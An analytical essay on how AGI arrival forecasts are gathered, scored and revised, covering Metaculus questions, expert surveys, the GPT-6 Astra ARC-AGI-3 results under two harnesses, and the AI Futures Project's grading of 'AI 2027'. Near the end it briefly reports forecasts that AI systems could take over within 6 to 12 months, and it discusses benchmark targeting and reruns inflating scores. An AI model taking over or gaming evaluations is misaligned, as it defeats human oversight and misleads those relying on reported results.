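Brooks records his version of "never" as "not before 2050". When hundreds of people forecast together, the organizers have to decide how participants can answer "never" and how to treat that answer when combining all the answers into one date. These choices can move the published date by decades.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of general AI. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single AI system that can do four things:

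- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
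- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

Reports in early 2026 held that only the Atari game remained.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is stricter. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which adversarial judges can send images and audio as well as text, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on the MMLU and APPS tests. Manifold's question of the same name copies these rules. Someone who expects AI to match people at every cognitive task within a few years might still give a late date because of the model car, if they share Brooks's doubts about robot hands.

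The table gives each question's median date at several points in time. The December 2024 figure comes from a copy under an older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and the March 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

| Date of the copy | Weakly general AI | Wait from that date | First general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 24 months | – |
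| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months | October 2032 |

In 19 months, the forecasters' median date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later, although AI models improved a great deal in that time. Most of the shift follows from their own earlier forecast and doesn't show that they became more sceptical. In August 2025 they gave a 25% chance of arrival before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it was on dates that had passed by late July 2026. Without that part, the median of the old forecast moves to around the middle of 2029. The actual median was August 2028, so the crowd expected weakly general AI sooner than its old forecast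 implied, even though its date had moved later.

The wording also delays the date, because somebody has to build one system that meets all four criteria, test it and announce the result. Developers have little commercial reason to prove that their latest model can play a game from 1984, and the Loebner Prize no longer runs, so the median is partly a forecast of when someone will choose to run the test. The reasons that forecasters list on the site do little to separate these causes. In October 2025, the two reasons with the most votes on the question's page (Anthony, 2020) were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

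### Scoring "later or never"

A forecaster on the easier question spreads probability over dates up to 1 January 2200 and can leave some beyond that date. The leftover probability covers 2201, 3000 and "never" without distinguishing between them. Metaculus uses a form of log score that works like the censored log score with a scoring date known in advance. If the event has not happened by the end of the range, the score depends on the probability the forecaster left beyond it.

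In August 2025 the crowd left 2.3% beyond 2200. Compare it with a sceptic who gave 80% to "never" and 1% to each of the next 20 years:

| Outcome | Crowd's log score | Sceptic's log score |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2026 | about −1.6 | −4.6 |
| No arrival by 2200 | −3.8 | −0.2 |

The scoring treats the two sides fairly, but the sceptic has to wait until 2200 for the good score.

The 2.3% is too unstable to be read as the crowd's probability of "never". Six weeks earlier, on 18 July, Metaculus showed 1.5% beyond 2200. By the end of August, only 11 more people had forecast, and the median date had become two weeks earlier even though the share beyond 2200 had grown. The stricter question had only 1.4% beyond its last date, in 2199, although a harder event should be at least as likely never to happen. People who think general AI is impossible also have little reason to spend time on a website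 predicting its date. The easier question's background text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, cites a survey in which 20% of AI researchers thought the chance of general AI would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

Manifold's copy of the stricter question has a different problem. It shows an expected year, 2036, on a scale that ends in 2100. "Never" can't be averaged as a year, so a trader who believes it can only bet on 2100. The market would show the same 2036 if traders gave 95% to dates averaging 2033 and the other 5% to "never", entered as 2100.

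### The "never" box

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey that included "never" as an answer. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, including attendees of two conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors, and 170 replied. The questionnaire defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which such AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each probability, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

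| Chance that such AI exists | Median year | Ticked "never" | Probability of "never" implied by a tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2 people (1.2%) | More than 90% |
| 50% | 2040 | 7 people (4.1%) | More than 50% |
| 90% | 2075 | 28 people (16.5%) | More than 10% |

The 16.5% is therefore the share of experts who gave "never" more than a 10% chance, not the share who thought such AI would never exist. If everyone who ticked the box at one level also ticked it at the higher ones, two people gave "never" over 90%, five gave it between 50% and 90%, 21 gave it between 10% and 50%, and the remaining 142 gave it 10% at most. That puts the group's average probability of "never" between 4% and 18%.

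Even that range leaves out the possibility that general AI never arrives because a war or other catastrophe ends the research. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

They also left the "never" answers out of their medians and averages. Omitting seven answers hardly affects the 50% date, but at the 90% level they omitted 28, so 2075 is the median only of those who named a year. Counting those 28 answers as later than any year would move the median to the 60th percentile of the named years.

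Some respondents seem to have contradicted themselves. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to such AI, 17.8%, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", according to the survey's results page at PT-AI. Only seven ticked "never" when asked by what year such AI would have a 50% chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 either gave a year or skipped that question. They may have read "no method" as "no single method".

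"Never" was a far more common answer in an earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Müller and Bostrom obtained these unpublished results from the organizers. Attendees had to choose one of five boxes, and they may have taken "every other aspect" to include emotion or consciousness, which a definition based on professions does not suggest. On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought.

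By October 2026 "never" was a rare answer. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers that month, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 3.9% said general AI could not be built, while 22.3% said it already existed. The 3.9% is four people, and sampling error alone would allow anything from about 1.5% to 10%. Just over half thought that general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought the same of superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts. Evidently, far more of these researchers think present methods are insufficient than answer "never".

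### An 80% chance, and then 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 80% and 2050 among the experts, and 80% and 2047 among the superforecasters.

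Under the Institute's definition, a commercially available system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The year 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. To get an overall forecast, multiply each conditional probability by 80%:

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
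|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057. A headline that experts expect general AI by 2050 would omit the condition.

The multiplication is approximate because 80% and 2050 are medians of separate lists of answers, and the expert who gave the median answer on one list may not have given it on the other. The table shows two ways of pairing the same answers from three hypothetical experts.

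| Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if so, first pairing | Overall | Chance by 2050 if so, second pairing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 20% | 16% | 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 50% | 48% |
| **Median: 80%** | **50%** | **30%** | **50%** | **48%** |

The two original lists have medians of 80% and 50% in both cases, which multiply to 40%, but the median overall forecast is 30% in one case and 48% in the other. Calculating it exactly requires multiplying each panelist's two answers before taking the median.

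The remaining 20% also covers outcomes other than "never". It includes general AI that arrives after 2100, costs six times as much as human labour, or is kept by a company for its own use. The panel might also fail to agree about a system that meets the definition, much as the writers in *Nature* disagreed about current models. A majority could also accept a system that doesn't meet the definition, so the 80% is a forecast of the panel's verdict, which may differ from what the technology can do.

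In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, then reported the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. But a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose a scenario answers "30%" whether they are 99% or 51% sure of that figure. After readers objected, the Institute reworded its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority.

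### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates by which each group of researchers expected a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the earlier dates for every occupation.

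| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In the latest survey, the date for machines that can do every occupation is 56 years after the date for machines that can do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are unsure why the dates differ. The review attributes the later date to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. But the AI Impacts definition requires only that such machines "could be built", although respondents may have read it as also requiring deployment.

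Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined another effect of wording in the 2023 survey. Half of the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For machines able to do every task, the first group's median put a 50% chance 20 years away, while the second group's gave 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. For machines able to do every occupation, the first group's median put a 50% chance 70 years away, while the second group's gave 10% within 50 years. Someone could therefore accurately quote the survey as giving a 50% chance by 2043 or a 10% chance by 2073, depending on the milestone and the wording of the question.

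AI Impacts asked for numbers, so respondents who thought something would never happen had to answer with an enormous number of years or a probability of zero. Some evidently gave enormous numbers of years. The median wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 70 years, but the average was 784,000. Adamczewski concluded that averaging the years did not give a usable result.

Fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers can erase some of the remaining doubt. Earlier analysts used the gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so often can't match all three answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years after the survey, leaving 10% for "later or never", but the fitted curve put that chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski's replacement curves match every answer, though they make little difference to the combined result.

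How the analyst combines the curves matters much more. Earlier analysts averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median instead and merged the two definitions.

| Method, 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

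Averaging gives weight to people who put the probability near zero for centuries, and their answers push the 80% date for occupations to 2843. The median is largely unaffected by how extreme a minority is, and Adamczewski's 80% date is earlier than either of the others. He had very low confidence that the median was an improvement and chose it for convenience. It is probably the worse choice for a reader interested in "never", because it hides the people who believe it. Adamczewski's charts of individual answers show more. The probabilities for every occupation by 2100 include one large group near 0% and another near 100%, and a significant minority still has doubts even for the year 2500.

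AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest survey to 19,874 addresses, and only about 10% of recipients replied. The group thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names.

### How accurate these groups have been

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. In the figures Müller and Bostrom reproduce, 37% of answers were 50 years or less and 25% were more than 50 years. The forecasts of 50 years or less had all expired by 2022, without any agreement that computers had reached that level. Michie's published figures have no category for "never".

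More recent forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, at least on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters predicted the best AI scores by June 2025 on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that the AI experts had given the actual results chances of only 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and that the superforecasters underestimated progress even more. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a survey in late 2025, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

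The panel's forecasts from spring 2026 soon looked low as well. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

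All these misses concern benchmarks, and progress on a benchmark can be faster than progress towards general AI. On the arrival of general AI itself, the Metaculus crowd erred slightly in the other direction. It gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive before 9 January 2026, and none did, but this is weak evidence of anything because the forecast was only 25%.

The benchmark misses are a better reason to bring dates forward than to lower the probability of "never", and the superforecasters' answers have changed in roughly that way. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a median chance of 20.5% that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of general AI by 2050, and 74.8% by 2100. Their 2026 answers imply a little over 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The chance by 2050 roughly doubled, while the chance of no general AI this century fell only from about 25% to 20%. However, the two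 questions have different judges and definitions, and only about 30 superforecasters answered the first.

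## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and the forecasts it changed

A surprising benchmark score should change a forecast of general AI only if the benchmark is relevant to general AI. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to be relevant in this way. When the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, he said what fast progress on it would mean. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made that progress, and Chollet revised his forecast to expect general AI sooner.

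### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games that don't tell the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize says a player has to explore the game, work out how it behaves, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The foundation defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test measures efficiency as well as success.

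For each game, ARC Prize recorded ten people playing for the first time and took the second-best of them as the human baseline, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. An AI system's score on each level is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1%, not 10%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time without losing points.

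People solved all 135 games. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. ARC Prize planned to stop a system after five times the human number of attempts. If that means five times the actions, any level a system completes is worth at least (1/5)², or 4%. In that case, Gemini completed at most about 9% of the levels by weight, so it scored low because it failed to finish levels rather than because it finished them slowly.

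### What Chollet said before the result

Chollet had been arguing that companies could no longer reach general intelligence simply by making models larger. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his complaint that the focus on size had confused memorized skill with intelligence. In a post that Willison quotes, he also cautioned that passing his own ARC-AGI-1 test showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but revealed little about how close a system was to human intelligence.

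He considered ARC-AGI-3 more meaningful. In April 2026 Semafor reported his view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards general AI. He had therefore specified in advance what evidence would change his forecast and in which direction, but not how quickly scores had to improve or how far the forecast would move.

Chollet had also roughly predicted the result. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a Hacker News thread with intenex, he expected AI systems to reach the top of ARC-AGI-3's scale in about one year. He warned that scores would rise fast if AI companies targeted the test. A high score should therefore have had a limited effect on his forecast of general AI, because he already expected it and because targeting could raise scores quickly without much progress towards general AI.

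Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose slowly at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, extended the line on the chart and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%.

### One model, two scores

On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

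The table gives Astra's score at four settings for how much the model reasons, and the cost of each run to the nearest $1,000.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

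With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did. With the Standard harness, Astra cost more to run at lower effort because it needed more actions to get through each game.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did too. This comparison mixes harnesses and gives a gain of 92 points. The gain is 55 points with the Standard harness for both models and about 70 with the adapter for both. The 70-point figure relies on the ARC-AGI-3 scorecard's estimate that Sol would have scored around 30%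 with the adapter, as quoted in a Hacker News thread started by kibae, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*.

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but the adapter score may be better for comparing it with people, who remembered what they had just tried. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* says rival developers can't access the adapter, while TNW says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both could be right, since those features come with OpenAI's models and a rival would have to build its own version.

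ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard at launch because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for a particular task. In tests with Duke University, a hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The objection to custom harnesses is weaker for the adapter, which supplies memory and, according to ARC Prize, no information about any particular game.

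Astra beat the median human tester on 96% of levels, but the benchmark's scores compare a system with the second-best of ten people, which is a harder standard.

OpenAI changed five figures on its launch page after the launch, according to Fortune's reporting, cited by TNW. One was a hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI's advance copy for journalists had given a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort. The 99.9% figure matches the run at high effort, so OpenAI probably replaced one run with a higher-scoring one. ARC Prize's scores were still 62.7% and 99.9% in late October, according to EconoTimes (2026).

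### How far Chollet moved

Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his forecast of general AI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The article relays a report by The Decoder and does not give his old or new date.

"Twice as fast" doesn't mean he halved his forecast. If a forecaster expected general AI in eight years, cutting the wait to four would assume that all the remaining work will go twice as fast. If only half of it does, the wait falls to six years. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in small, closed games, so a forecaster who halved the whole wait because of it would be assuming a lot about the other work that general AI requires.

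If the adapter score counts, the phrase fits Chollet's February prediction fairly well, because Astra saturated the test in about seven months instead of the roughly twelve he predicted. By the Standard score, no model had saturated the test in September, and his prediction was still open.

A month after the launch, TechRadar's quote of the day was an old remark by Chollet that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The article, Afifi-Sabet (2026), *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, doesn't mention that he revised his forecast in September. Chollet could still believe the remark, since it concerns the past, but anyone who relied on the article would have thought he was a sceptic whose forecast hadn't changed.

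### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, drew a much stronger conclusion. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) reports that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the launch briefing and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had built general AI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said he personally thought "we're there", according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*.

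Brockman could have used GDPval, an existing OpenAI benchmark that covers tasks from 44 occupations. Of the company's own benchmarks, it is the closest to the OpenAI Charter's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra at launch, and EconoTimes still reported none in late October. Tech Trenches concedes that neither a high score nor the lack of one would settle whether Astra is general AI. Still, it is hard to see how a result on abstract games could show that a system meets a definition about work.

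Brockman came close to making a forecast when he told reporters that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. His remark could be scored if it were given a probability, a date in 2028 and a panel to judge whether it came true.

In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Yet Siegler observes that Altman, like Brockman, presented Astra's launch as a moment people would look back on as the arrival of AGI. Altman had not offered a test to replace the term, so Astra could not be judged against any standard he had set earlier.

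ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, pointed out that the foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The test's games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world. The foundation was therefore being consistent when it declined to call Astra general AI. Taken together with Chollet's comment in April, its position was that a fast rise in scores should move a forecast towards general AI without settling the question.

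Marcus did not accept Astra's score as proof of general AI, and his ten tasks had been on record since 2024. Other sceptics had been less specific. In the thread with intenex, one commenter objected that Astra still had to pass the Turing test. Another replied that models had been passing it since about GPT-4.5 and asked which version of the test they meant.

Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research firm Forrester classed Astra as an early form of general AI, based on its learning, collaboration and tool-building. Forrester's analysts admitted that the model learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. The AGI Society thought the published evidence didn't support the claim.

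### A likelihood ratio for each harness

Suppose that in March 2026 forecaster A, who gives "never" an 80% probability, had written down how likely certain scores were by the end of September, both if general AI is coming and if it never arrives. The numbers are hypothetical. A's probability for the adapter score depends on whether A counts the adapter as outside help or as ordinary memory.

| Result by the end of September | If "coming" | If "never" | Likelihood ratio | A's new "never" |
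|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60%, Standard | 30% | 12% | 2.5 | 62% |
| Over 95%, adapter seen as outside help | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 76% |
| Over 95%, adapter seen as ordinary memory | 20% | 5% | 4 | 50% |

If the adapter is outside help, a high score should not be very surprising, because people can build software that makes up for a model's weaknesses. According to TNW, a similar harness that Nvidia later built took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If the adapter only gives a model the memory that every human player has, then 99.9% means Astra learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as a good human player. Someone who expects general AI never to arrive should have thought such a result very unlikely within six months.

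A forecaster who chooses between these readings after seeing the scores can end up anywhere from 50% to 76%. The Standard score is the safer choice because ARC Prize set its rule against custom harnesses before the result, Chollet's April comment referred to scores obtained under that rule, and the adapter was new in September.

A also cannot count both scores in full, because they come from one model playing the same kind of game. Multiplying the two ratios, 2.5 and 4, would cut "never" to 29%. But once A knows that Astra got 62.7% without its full memory, a nearly perfect score with it is likely under both "coming" and "never". If A puts the chance of that at 80% under "coming" and 70% under "never", the adapter score has a ratio of only 1.14 and lowers "never" from 62% to 58%.

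The ratio of 2.5 also covers the whole rise in scores since March. A forecaster who had already revised after Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% should make a smaller revision in September, because 62.7% was much less surprising by then. If no model had passed 60% by the end of September, A should have raised the probability of "never" to 83%.

Chollet asked when general AI would arrive, not whether. The same arithmetic works for "within five years" against "later". Someone who gave "within five years" a 30% chance would move to 52% with a likelihood ratio of 2.5, but only to 35% with a ratio of 1.25.

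### Training for the test

A commenter in the thread with intenex called the result "harnessmaxxing" and an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Chollet made much the same point in February when he warned that once a test is public, a developer can build thousands of similar games and train a model on them.

ARC Prize's defence is partly that it scored Astra on unpublished games, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers. The ban on custom harnesses is meant to keep out strategies written for particular games. The foundation also replaces its tests as AI systems catch up, and describes its purpose as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and general AI. Sol has already scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

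These measures don't prevent practice on similar games. Each new test targets what current systems do badly, so a low score is weak evidence of how much remains to be done. A forecaster should therefore keep each test's result on record after a harder test replaces it.

The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy made a related complaint about companies that rerun evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. This practice could explain the change from 98.6% to 99.9% in OpenAI's announcement, but not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which ARC Prize measured itself.

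If OpenAI had trained Astra mainly for games like these, the model should have improved much less on other tests than on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 61 on the launch version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as Sol. It did worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, the firm's test of workplace tasks, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. But its hallucination rate on the firm's knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, and it ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version the next day.

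OpenAI evidently improved Astra at more than games, but the gains were too uneven to treat ARC-AGI-3 as a measure of general ability. For forecaster A, that favours a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than to 4.

### Evidence from November

In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it was highly intelligent but very bad at working out what a user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 tests the ability to infer an unstated goal, among other abilities, so if he is right, skill at finding the goal of a game doesn't reliably carry over to understanding a request. His judgement is only weak evidence about the September score, because it is about a later model and is based on users' reports and his own impressions.

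Many forecasters reconsidered their dates that month for a different reason, a METR report on AI research and development. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who had once given AI an 8% chance of an olympiad gold, thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many sceptics did not change their views. Evidence about how fast AI is speeding up its own development bears more directly on the date of general AI than scores on abstract games do, so it could reasonably justify a larger revision.

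## Self-graded forecasts and outside ledgers

The report of Chollet's revised forecast included no dates. The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes its old and new dates and explains the change whenever it revises a forecast. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then develops into superintelligence during 2027. Two of the group's members, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, have since graded the scenario in public and revised their own dates several times.

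### Grading "AI 2027"

Most of the scenario is a story, but it includes figures for things like test scores and company revenue. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared 15 of these figures with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 100% means the world kept up with the scenario and 50% means it moved half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
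|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| A lead of 3–9 months over rivals | 0–2 months |

Their overall figure was about 65%. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

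The choice matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo use the pace to predict dates. The scenario's takeoff begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so takeoff would start in December 2027. At 84%, they become 25, so it would start in May 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved their own estimate to mid-2028 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

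They also found a mistake in a graph they had shared in April 2025. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, was advancing at 66% of the pace on that graph but at 104% of the pace their model typically predicted. They published both numbers, and readers who saw only one would have thought the forecast was either well off or almost exactly right.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up software research. One of the scenario's authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. The grade therefore combines an error about 2025 with an error about the starting point.

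They graded the story more loosely. They judged most of it to be on pace, often with remarks such as "seems fairly accurate", and admitted that one passage had been true before they published it. A reader asked how they could grade the leading company's advantage without saying which company was leading.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised their estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Kokotajlo used 75%. The increase doesn't show that progress sped up, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions from the calculation. SWE-bench scores had risen only a fifth as much as predicted, so leaving them out would by itself raise the average. Leaving out the computing predictions, which were mostly on pace, may have lowered it. They disclosed these changes, but grading the same set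 of predictions both times would have shown whether progress sped up.

The forecasters called their scenario's chapter on mid-2026 "more of a miss". It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects, which doesn't seem to have happened. Their largest numerical error was about how important the public considers AI. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. They may be right, but any forecaster can say this after a miss, so the bad grade on the original measure has to stand.

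### Later, then earlier

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed their past median dates for AGI in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
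| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Some of the early entries are reconstructions. Kokotajlo's 2070, for instance, is a guess based on the 30% chance he once gave human-level AI by 2040. Even so, the table shows that the recent changes are comparatively small. Kokotajlo's date moved about 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, and then moved later by three or four years.

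The project's later revisions are mostly about an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". AI reaches it when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI Futures Model*, which forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than their old model did. The forecast moved in large part because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

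In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's measurements. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 months, rather than every 5.5, and Lifland estimated every 4.5.

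Kokotajlo had also lowered his threshold. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to be 80% reliable on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he cut this to one year. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it reaches the lower threshold about six months sooner, so this judgement could account for roughly a third of his revision. He listed it separately, so a reader who was not impressed by Opus 4.6 can leave it out.

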